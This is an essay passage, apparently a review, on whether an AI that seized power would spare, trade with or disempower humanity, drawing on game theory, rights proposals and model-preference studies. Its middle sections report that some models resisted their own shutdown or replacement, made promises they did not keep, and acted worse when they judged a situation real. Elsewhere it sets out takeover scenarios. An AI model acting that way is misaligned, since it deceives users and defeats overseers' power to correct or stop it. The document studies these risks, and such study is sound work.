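A deeper objection is that an AI that cares slightly about people need not give up a slight share of its resources for them. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Saving eight billion people is then worth eight million stars to it, so it would give up the Sun for them. But suppose that sparing people delays it by a month, and that it loses a galaxy of a hundred billion stars as a result. For this AI, losing the galaxy is more than ten thousand times worse than losing everyone on Earth, even if the galaxy is only a billionth of all that it will ever own. In terms of the earlier condition, w > s, Christiano and Greenblatt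 show that the gain from not sparing people is a tiny share of the total, but their argument also requires that the value the AI places on human survival grow with its wealth.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of all matter would probably not spare anyone, but he thinks other kinds of concern are natural too. Few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or wipe out harmless aliens to take their planet, however much good they could do with it. They treat killing as something to avoid, without first weighing it against what they would gain. The disagreement seems to be about whether an AI's concern would work more like this moral restraint or more like one goal to be traded off against others. Critics think such restraints are peculiar to humans, and that an AI would reason them away as it became more capable.

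### A higher estimate

A reply to Greenblatt estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. Its author thinks a superintelligence would kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, giving the AI a reason to exterminate them even if it had been willing to let them live. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths soar. The author compares this to fatal airliner crashes, most of which kill either everyone on board or a small minority, because only a narrow range of impacts kills about half. The author also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly compare its options by how many galaxies it stood to lose, since present models often seem erratic when they defy people.

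The overall forecast behind the 89% gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in captivity, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If half of humanity dies in the middle group, then

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89.

The 89% figure holds only if none of the 63% involves a takeover. Anyone who thinks an AI could take over almost bloodlessly, by making itself indispensable and then impossible to remove, would have to count some of those cases as takeovers, which would lower the 89%.

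The airliner comparison is also weaker than it looks, because an AI could choose whom to kill and when to stop, while nobody chooses how hard a plane hits the ground. But the argument about resistance does reveal a gap in Greenblatt's calculation. He treats deaths from industrial expansion mainly as a side effect that a slight motive could prevent. If people can still do damage when the expansion begins, the AI has to weigh its slight concern for them against a military threat as well as a month's delay.

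### What language models prefer

Studies of present language models offer some evidence on whether training instils concern for people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 and made them pick the one they preferred. They then gave each outcome x an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen so that the formula

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

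fitted the answers as closely as possible. Here Φ is the function that turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If a model's choices were random or contradictory, no set of values would fit well. The fit improved as models became more capable, and the largest models almost never preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

Some of the values were alarming. By these calculations, GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this finding does not show that models actively resist such changes.

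The exchange rates depended heavily on the wording of the question. Models were asked which state of the world they would prefer, which could be read as asking which piece of news was more welcome. A reader reran part of the experiment with prompts that spelled out who would die under each option, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The study's first author replied that letting models reason before they answered also brought the rates much closer to one.

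Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this sensitivity. They put the same choices to five models as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed much more, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where that death could occur. It did so for two regions in a video blog script and for none in the other three tasks.

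The instability in these results matters little for the argument from slight concern, because a model whose valuation of a life doubles from one task to the next still gives that life vastly more weight than a billionth. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. This preference also helps the argument, since an AI that cared equally about every animal would have far more creatures to protect and would need far more resources to do it. If a superintelligence kept anything like these preferences, they would be more than strong enough for Christiano's argument.

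It is less clear whether the answers reveal preferences at all. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that leading models mostly match a profile outside the natural range of human values, at the extreme that society most approves of. We would expect this if training had taught the models which answers people endorse, and it could do that without making them care about anyone.

Tests of what models do are more mixed. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents decisions about their own shutdown, replacement or retraining in 142 scenarios with a simulated user. Across 15 models, the agents put preserving themselves ahead of what the user needed in 26.4% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sometimes an agent promised to take a step towards its own replacement or shutdown but never did. These results show that concern for what people want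 can be outweighed by other motives even when the stakes are low, though failing a user in this way is very different from letting people die. The range also suggests that training strongly influences the result.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether models help other AIs, for instance by comforting one in distress or giving up time on a shared computer. Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when it had to give up less to do so. This finding fits the argument, since a superintelligence that was kind whenever kindness required little sacrifice would presumably spare people. But the recipients were AIs, and Claude and Gemini treated members of their own model families better than others, which is discouraging for humans. Cassel and colleagues also warn that helpful behaviour may have causes other than concern for the recipient, such as a general aversion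 to anything that resembles harm.

Models may behave differently when they think the stakes are real. In the simulated scenarios of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. A superintelligence that had taken control would know that people were no longer testing it. It might also revise its values as it reflected on them, and no experiment on present models can show which values would remain.

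There is a further reason for caution in applying these results to Greenblatt's sum, because an AI that takes over is not a typical AI. Suppose that 90% of superintelligences would care about people, that one in ten of these would take over anyway, and that half of the uncaring ones would. Among those that took over, the share that cared would be

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.05) ≈ 64%.

The size of the drop depends on how strongly concern for people deters an AI from seizing power. Strong concern would probably stop many AIs, whereas slight concern would stop hardly any. The correction should therefore lower Greenblatt's 30% figure for a strong motive more than it lowers his 85% figure for a slight one.

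## The view that self-interest would lead it to trade

An AI with no concern for people might still leave them alive if it gained more by dealing with them than by robbing them. Feudal lords were far stronger than their serfs but usually took only part of the harvest. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies the economics of such rulers to a superintelligence that wants resources, is stronger than people and gives their welfare no weight. He asks when it would choose not to take everything.

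### Four situations, each worse for people

Thompson's example is an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

Suppose that people can still punish theft, for instance by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. The AI moves first, and people then decide whether to punish. The AI gains S from unpunished theft, gains a smaller amount E from trade, and loses P if people punish its theft, so S > E > −P. People gain from trade, lose H if they let a theft pass, and lose C if they punish it, so they punish only if C < H. In that case the AI expects punishment and trades. If punishing would harm people more than the theft did, as shutting down the internet over one stolen shipment of zinc would, the AI steals and people put up with it.

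Now suppose that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each dominant in its own territory. Every year it can trade, steal everything, or skim, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. People see what it does and can move some of their production to a rival's territory, and Thompson assumes that after a full theft they do so for good. The AI never trades, because skimming gains it more. It has to choose between a large haul S followed by a small income s every year, and a moderate income T every year, where S > T > s. Let δ be the value it places on a gain next year relative to the same gain this year. It skims if

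T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. People lose some of their zinc every year but avoid losing all of it.

If a single AI rules everywhere, or rival AIs collude, people cannot leave and have no other move in the game. But if the AI took everything, they would have little reason to produce much afterward, so it would have less to take the next year. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a settled ruler plunders less than a passing bandit because he has a stake in what his subjects produce. Here the AI taxes people instead of skimming, and the condition is the same as before, with T as the yearly tax.

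As an illustration, suppose that seizing everything yields 100 once and nothing afterwards, while a tax yields 40 every year. The tax is worth

40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ),

which is more than 100 if δ is above 0.6. The AI therefore prefers to tax if it values next year's gain at more than 60% of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can have backups and no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate, since people would invest more if they trusted the limit. He also warns against training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a way to make them easier to shut down. A powerful AI with such preferences would have more reason to plunder.

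In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything and has no stake in what people produce later. This time people move first. The AI will steal any surplus, so they produce only what they need. It can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to make. Its payoffs are S for stealing a surplus, E for trade, I for ignoring people and s for stealing from people who have almost nothing, with S > E > I > s. If β is the value it places on a later delivery relative to an immediate one, it pays in advance when βE ≥ I. With E = 80 and I = 50, β must be at least 0.625. People then deliver the zinc, because the AI would otherwise take what it is owed by force. A less patient AI ignores them, and they live at subsistence level. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial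 west central Africa. People don't need to organise, since nobody gains by producing a surplus for the AI to steal. But the AI in this game can't threaten people into working, as real bandits often do.

Thompson concludes that three conditions must hold together for the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival, and the AI is too impatient to care about what they would produce later. Much of what he counts as avoiding that outcome would still be subjugation, and he accepts that slavery fits the same equations. He expects a patient owner to give slaves food, healthcare and education where this raises their output, and to avoid cruelty that lowers it. Such treatment depends on how hard the slaves are to replace. Many sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep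 the ones they had alive.

### Rights for AIs

Law might establish trade between people and AIs while people can still punish an AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which an AI is a company's property and the company may delete or retrain it at will. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. An attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, as software companies routinely do with faulty products.

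Salib and Goldstein argue that the obvious legal remedies would fail. Threatening the AI with penalties adds little if it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts along with the loser. People who granted the AI a right not to be deleted would be tempted to withdraw it later, and the AI would know this.

Instead, they propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, then make more deals like it, each small enough for a court to enforce. In their model each trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 trades a side has earned more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

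That calculation ignores discounting, which could make any number of trades insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say it would merely increase the number required. If each trade is worth δ times the previous one, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a discount of 5% a year, one trade a day would be worth about 21,000, which is enough, but one trade a week would be worth only about 3,000, less than attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so they could well be right about the result, but the trades have to be frequent or valuable compared with what there is to seize.

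Peace is still not certain even when trade benefits both sides more than conflict. Each side does best to trade if the other trades, but if it expects an attack, it does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people mean to cooperate. They would not grant AIs the right to privacy or the right to copy or improve themselves, because these rights could upset the balance of power.

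Some experts fear that rights for AIs would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict and the law has ways of resolving this, so the law could likewise balance an AI's rights against people's safety. This addresses whether people would be allowed to use the switch, but a superintelligence might be able to stop them anyway.

There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less interfaith conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups are all human and have similar abilities, and none of them could make everything that the other side sells at a tiny fraction of the price.

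Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, for which a war with humanity would be damaging or risky. If the first AI that people consider for rights could win with trivial losses, they write, "We are dead either way." They think a superintelligence could be far more capable than people and still be unable to win that easily, because people facing defeat could destroy things it wants. For example, governments could prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. Most ordinary computing doesn't need such chips, so people would lose much less than the AI.

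An AI might trade peacefully, grow rich and use its wealth to become strong enough to win a war against people. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights could therefore turn a war that people might have won into one they would certainly lose. They would make the rights conditional on duties, such as disclosing what the AI uses its computers for and not buying weapons or political influence. The penalties for breaking these duties would have to deter an AI that expected to be beyond punishment soon.

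### Why compromise can be cheaper than war

War destroys things that both sides want. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect to get 40% on average by fighting. Salib and Goldstein point out that the 20% a war would destroy is available for a compromise that leaves both better off.

The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger. Let p be the AI's chance of winning and c the share of resources that the war would destroy. If they fight, the AI can expect p(1 − c) of the resources and people (1 − p)(1 − c), which add up to 1 − c. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20%, the AI can expect 79.2% and people 0.8%. Both sides would then prefer any deal that leaves people with between 0.8% and 20.8%. Being weaker would get people worse terms, but it wouldn't by itself rule out a deal, and a small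 share of a much richer world could still be a lot of wealth.

Rivalry between AIs of unequal strength may give them a further reason to compromise with people. A weaker AI that helped to rob humanity would have reason to fear being robbed next. Governments could easily confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, but they don't, partly because younger people would then stop trusting that their own savings were safe. AIs face a similar risk, since newer models make them obsolete. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own the computers they run on and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argues that AIs would keep supporting this arrangement because it would protect them from one another as well as from people.

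However, AIs could agree to respect one another's property but not people's. European settlers in North America upheld property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there, and rivalry between the colonial powers did not prevent this. AIs would find it harder to exclude people if the AIs' own wealth depended on contracts with them, but they could move that wealth elsewhere first.

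A bargain must also survive changes in strength. An AI with a 60% chance of winning this year might have a 99% chance next year, and would then have reason to demand new terms. If people foresee this, they have a reason to attack while they still can. Salib and Goldstein compare this with Thucydides' claim that the growth of Athenian power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, led to the Peloponnesian War. The room for a deal also shrinks as the AI gets better at winning without destroying resources. If it has a 99.9% chance of victory and the war would destroy only 0.1% of resources, it will leave people at most about 0.2% of them.

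### What comparative advantage guarantees

Trade can keep the peace in the long term only if people have something worth buying every year. The usual argument that they would, even if an AI did everything better, is based on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do to perform it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she would lose $500 of legal work by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty.

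A superintelligence could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. It pays people to maintain its servers, because every hour its chips spend controlling a repair robot is an hour not spent on primes. Thompson uses the same principle to explain why an AI that could make zinc more efficiently than people would still want the zinc they make. The AI might have better uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering.

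The principle of comparative advantage is sound. Whenever two parties give up different amounts of one good to make another, some trade can leave both better off. But the principle assumes that each party keeps what it owns, and it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on.

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine can do one worker's job on 50 watts, while the land and energy needed to keep that worker alive could supply 5,000 watts. An AI short of energy would pay the worker at most 50 watts, because beyond that it would save energy by using the machine. A worker who owned a farm could accept 40 watts and be slightly better off, and the AI would save 10. A worker who had to live on that wage would earn less than 1% of what they needed. If the AI could seize the farm, it would gain enough energy to run a hundred of the machines. Comparative advantage holds in all these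 cases, but whether the worker survives depends on who controls the land.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and say that much depends on which resource limits the AI. If it is short of computer chips, it can gain by employing people, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has an incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage, perhaps with fusion power, and would then be limited by chips. This would help people for as long as chips stayed scarce. But an AI with abundant energy could presumably build more chip factories, which would also need land and materials.

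### Ants and better trading partners

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humanity often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that this underrates ants, which could clean pipes, chase away other insects and look for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony that size might work for $5 a day in sugar. Based on how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, she guesses that a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for that money, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

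Grace thinks humans don't hire ants because humans can't tell ants what they want done or what they would give in return, whereas an AI could talk to people. She adds that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. Many people would put a plate of honey in the garden if the ants in their house would leave in exchange.

But Grace concedes that although ants can do things humans can't, people may eventually be unable to do anything that AIs can't do for themselves. She expects this to happen at some point, but not necessarily as soon as AIs become very powerful, so people might still be useful for some niche tasks for a while.

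Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner", or into a drone that works without payment. The argument is much stronger for the land, water and energy that people use than for their bodies. With those resources the AI could build machines designed for the work it wants done. To survive by trade alone, people would have to be more useful to it than those machines.

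This is a serious problem for Thompson's model, in which the AI's yearly income always falls after it seizes everything. The model doesn't include the option of clearing people off the land and putting machines there. Suppose that in the earlier illustration the machines would yield 50 a year, while people pay 40 in tax. Seizing everything would then bring in 100 at once and 50 a year afterwards, so even a very patient AI would gain more by seizing everything than by collecting the tax.

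Patience can even work against people. Suppose that there is nothing to seize at once, and that the AI must invest 200 this year to replace people with machines that yield 50 a year from next year on. It gains 10 a year by doing so, and the investment is worthwhile if

10δ / (1 − δ) > 200,

or δ > 0.952. An AI that values next year's gain at 90% of this year's will go on taxing people, while one that values it at 99% will replace them. Thompson is right that patience discourages plunder, but the most patient AI also has the most reason to invest in doing without people.

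Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people, for instance through pollution, they might pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could pay with. An AI that doesn't need human labour may still want the land people live on, and people can't pay it with land it is able to take.

This view then depends on people having something to sell that the AI could not make more efficiently with the same land and energy. At first they might have quite a lot to sell, because an AI without enough robots would need people to build and repair its machines. That advantage lasts only until it has enough robots. People could also sell their minerals, factories and land, but Salib and Goldstein admit that this protects people only until those resources have been sold, unless human labour is still valuable.

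Some things may be valuable because they come from humans. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer people to perform certain tasks, though this would be a preference of the AI's own, much like the slight concern for humans that Christiano hopes for. Shulman objected that Soares had ignored the scientific value of people, and an AI could learn things from an evolved species that it couldn't learn from one it had designed. But it might need only a few thousand people for that, or only detailed records of them. In acausal trade, the AI would keep people alive in exchange for something from another party, so people themselves wouldn't be trading with it.

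People could also offer not to fight. Like Grace's ants, they would need no skill for this, and the AI could not get the same peace by putting machines on their land. It would give them at most the value of what they could otherwise destroy or delay. That value might be considerable while people still ran the AI's power stations and chip factories, but it would fall as the AI built replacements out of their reach.

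## The view that people could live on without being in charge

People who had nothing left to sell and no means of fighting could still live on if the AI let them. Their lives might be wretched or very comfortable. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. In some, nobody builds a superintelligence or people keep one enslaved, and in others it replaces humanity. In four, people live alongside a superintelligence that they presumably could not remove.

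The protector god is an AI that knows and can do almost anything, and it tries to make people as happy as possible. It intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. People keep their governments and careers, but they have less control than they think and no chance to object to how the AI uses its power. Hiding would also limit how much the AI could help, since curing every disease overnight would reveal it. The arrangement should last as long as the AI wants it to, because people are unlikely to rebel against a ruler they don't believe exists. It is harder to see how it could begin if people had noticed the AI taking over.

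Under the benevolent dictator, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. They would be safe and presumably have plenty, but they could not change the rules or replace the ruler. Wars might end, since states would for the first time have an authority above them. Popular approval would help keep the peace, but it would be poor evidence that the AI ruled well, because an AI more persuasive than any human could produce that approval itself.

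In the zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. They get food and shelter but lose nearly everything else, including most of the people they knew. This would probably be the easiest arrangement to maintain, because a few thousand captives need little room and can't threaten anyone. The AI would need some reason to want specimens, but it wouldn't have to feel any affection for them.

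Tegmark's gatekeeper leaves people the most self-government. Its one goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as it can. People run their own affairs with the help of robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technological progress stops for good. Someone would have to design an AI to be this restrained, but an AI with independent goals might behave in much the same way if it feared rivals and slightly preferred to spare people.

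Innovation Vista, a consultancy, points out in its summary of the book that the protector god, the dictator and the zookeeper all coexist with people because they want to. The threat to these arrangements is therefore a change of mind in the AI rather than a human revolt. If the AI lost interest in people, or built successors that had none, people could do nothing about it. The protector god and the benevolent dictator also seem to care about people a great deal, and nobody can expect that much care from an AI whose goals nobody chose.

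### Plenty on a tiny share of resources

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much less concern would be enough for people to survive. According to the essay, if AI companies continue on their present course, people will probably survive and live as well as anyone can on a meagre share of resources, but never get more.

Goods and services are scarce today because they take labour and skill to produce. On this view, a superintelligence that had invented everything worth inventing could make whatever it liked, limited only by the amount of matter it had and how fast it could reach more. It could therefore turn any matter it let people have into about as good a home as physics allows, with little extra effort.

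According to the essay, a mature superintelligence would also have nothing to gain from treating people badly, because it would want nothing that they could produce. Factory farms make animals suffer as a side effect of getting something out of them, and conquerors have often mistreated their subjects for the same reason. Even a slight wish for people to be all right would be enough for a superintelligence to treat them well. The essay compares this to how people might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't let die out or suffer if they could prevent it safely and with hardly any effort.

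The essay puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion. Suppose that each has a hundred billion stars and that the AI leaves people the Sun. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times the power that people use today. Yet they would have only one star out of

(4 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²⁰.

People with a star to live on could all have enough for a very long time, but they could not grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. After the stars have burned out, a civilisation with a tiny store of resources would also have to shrink or end sooner than one with a large store.

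A fairly wide range of AI attitudes toward people may lead to this outcome. One reader objected that it needs a fragile balance, because people would die if the AI valued them a little less and would have real power if it valued them a little more. But an AI willing to give up one star in 4 × 10²⁰ would leave people the Sun, and an AI willing to give up 1% of all the stars, about four billion billion times as much, would still decide nearly everything itself. Every attitude between these two leads to comfort without power. The objection holds only if AIs tend to care about people either a lot or not at all.

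A more serious problem is that people have to survive until the AI has so many resources that it would barely notice the share it spent on them. Another reader suggested that an AI in a hurry might turn the whole biosphere into computers before it had any means of preserving people. The essay's author replied that even an AI willing to use very few resources on humanity could keep human genetic data and the contents of the internet and recreate humanity later. This is not what most people who hope to survive an AI takeover are hoping for, and the author accepts that it would kill everyone now alive. The author still counts it as preserving "the future of humanity", which in the essay means whatever develops out of present civilisation, possibly with no biological humans in it.

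### Whether a kind master leaves anyone free

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that people who lost control to computers might never get it back, and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. Some people like the idea, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who has said that he wants humans to be the family pet. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster, however kind the owner was.

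Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it could interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, and interference is arbitrary when the people it affects have no control over it. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than having nobody stop you from doing what you want, which is the more familiar view, because you may be getting your way only as long as someone powerful lets you. A horse is not free just because its rider lets it wander on a loose rein, since the rider can pull the reins at any time.

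Laws also interfere with people, but Pettit doesn't count the laws of a well-run democracy as domination, because citizens can contest them. Sparrow adds that citizens can overthrow the government as a last resort. Nothing similar would restrain a superintelligence. It might ask people what they wanted and provide it for ten thousand years, but they would still be living by its permission. Sparrow thinks they would be unfree even if it were certain never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if it couldn't act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit.

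Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", under which free people can look one another in the eye without having to grovel. Sparrow expects humanity to fail it. People would have good reason to flatter the AI, much as dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and people would find it hard to make plans while wondering how the AI might react.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this argument would also apply to God. If God exists and is all-powerful, people can't contest God's decisions or remove God from power. By Sparrow's reasoning, anyone who values freedom should hope that there is no God, however good God may be. Someone who finds this conclusion hard to accept has to give up one of the premises, and Luck suggests giving up the idea that people should want to be completely free.

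To show why, Luck imagines that humanity has grown decadent on technology that its AI helped to invent. To protect its life of luxury, humanity decides to attack every civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. It ends up destroying or dominating all sentient life unless its AI can act against human interests and stop the attack. An AI with that power dominates humanity, but Luck thinks it is plainly the better one to have. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power that their children can't control, because children would be worse off without it. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as they can have while something is able to stop them for the right reasons.

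The imaginary attack is a good reason to think that some things are worse than domination, but a follower of Pettit could agree and still count the lost freedom as a real loss. The comparison with parents is less helpful because children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, as Luck admits, and because children outgrow their parents' control, whereas the disempowerment would be permanent.

Luck's defence also applies only to a ruler that interferes for good reasons, and Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would be such a ruler. An AI that left people a star because it slightly preferred them alive would interfere when they got in its way, whether or not they were doing anything wrong.

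One weakness of Sparrow's argument is that it condemns the protector god and the zookeeper for the same reason, although almost everyone would much rather live under the protector god. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so the zoo could count as worse domination. But the zoo is worse in large part because people there have lost their homes, their work and most of their friends, and those losses matter whatever one thinks about freedom.

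### How much would be lost

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2025) distinguishes three ways AIs could disempower people. Domination means AIs have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives, with food, shelter, friendships and something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement means humanity has no say in the decisions that shape civilisation.

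Bales argues that AIs could gain power without people losing it, because power over others is different from the power to do things. If one party dominates another, the other necessarily loses power. But when a researcher discovers a cure for cancer, the researcher gains wealth and the patients gain power to live as they want. The argument that AIs will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about the power to do things, so it takes further argument to show that people would lose by it.

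An AI might want to control people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this applies only if its abilities fall within a certain range. A weak AI couldn't control humanity, and a very strong one might not need human labour or be threatened by human interference. So an AI might oppress people for a while as it grew stronger and then leave them alone, especially if its goals were modest. An AI with open-ended goals would still want the resources that people live on, even once it wanted nothing from the people themselves.

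In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might allow this because they care slightly about people or because they fear them. If people had weapons that were destructive enough and could survive a first strike, an AI with a galaxy to use might decide that taking the Earth was not worth the risk. Nobody in this scenario has to go hungry or take orders, but humanity has a say in almost nothing that happens.

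Many longtermists, who think the far future matters enormously because it could contain so many lives, would call this a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes extinction and anything else that permanently destroys most of the potential for a good future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the same concern, despite its cheerful picture of daily life. It argues that humanity would do better to wait a thousand years for superintelligence than to have it within ten years and keep only a small share of what it could have had.

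How great the loss is depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose that twice as many stars can support twice as many good lives, and that this is twice as good. Then people who keep one star in 4 × 10²⁰ have lost practically everything, and the difference between a comfortable life for all of them and extinction is too small to notice. Many readers will see that as a reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in energy does the same amount of good. Compared with what people use today, the Sun's whole output is about 13.3 tenfold increases and the output of every reachable star is about 33.9. With the Sun alone, people would get

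13.3 / 33.9 ≈ 39%

of the possible improvement. Both assumptions are crude, but people who disagree about whether comfortable disempowerment is a disaster may be disagreeing mostly about this.

Both calculations also treat whatever the AIs do with the other stars as worthless. Bales thinks the answer depends partly on whether the AIs' civilisation would be morally good, and on whether morality demands that as many resources as possible go to moral ends. He adds that the answer may change with time. Once there were huge numbers of AIs whose interests mattered morally, it might be fair for them to have most of the say, but that wouldn't mean people should create them.

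An article from the research group Forethought argues that if people hand control to AIs, it should be to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their minds. It warns about AIs that would fix 21st-century moral beliefs in place, and about amoral profit-maximisers that would take most of the world's resources. An AI misaligned by accident could resemble either of these, or it could fill the galaxy with something nobody would recognise as valuable.

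### Losing control without a takeover

People could also end up powerless without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human work and thought, and the paper argues that this dependence is much of the reason they serve people. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

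Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of the country's output goes to labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AIs did that work more cheaply, the money would mostly stop reaching workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has a reason to avoid enraging the whole population. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. It could also replace its police and soldiers with machines, and then nobody would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

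Culture depends on people too, since ideas have always needed human followers. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to other communities. If AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could thrive while doing people far more harm than any human community could survive.

This could happen without an AI plotting against anyone or even having its own goals. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that does the same falls behind its rivals. A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. A superintelligence that did have its own goals could then take over more easily, because people would already have lost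 much of their control.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. In this outcome, people may be richer and safer than ever and still hold elections, but AIs make most decisions, and most economic activity no longer has anything to do with what people want.

Critics of the paper think power is more likely to end up with a few people. AI-run companies would still have shareholders, who would receive the profits and could spend them as they liked. If voters were starving while factories built ever more computers, politicians would notice, and promising to fix this would be an easy way to win an election. For every human to end up powerless, something would also have to stop the shareholders and politicians from using their power.

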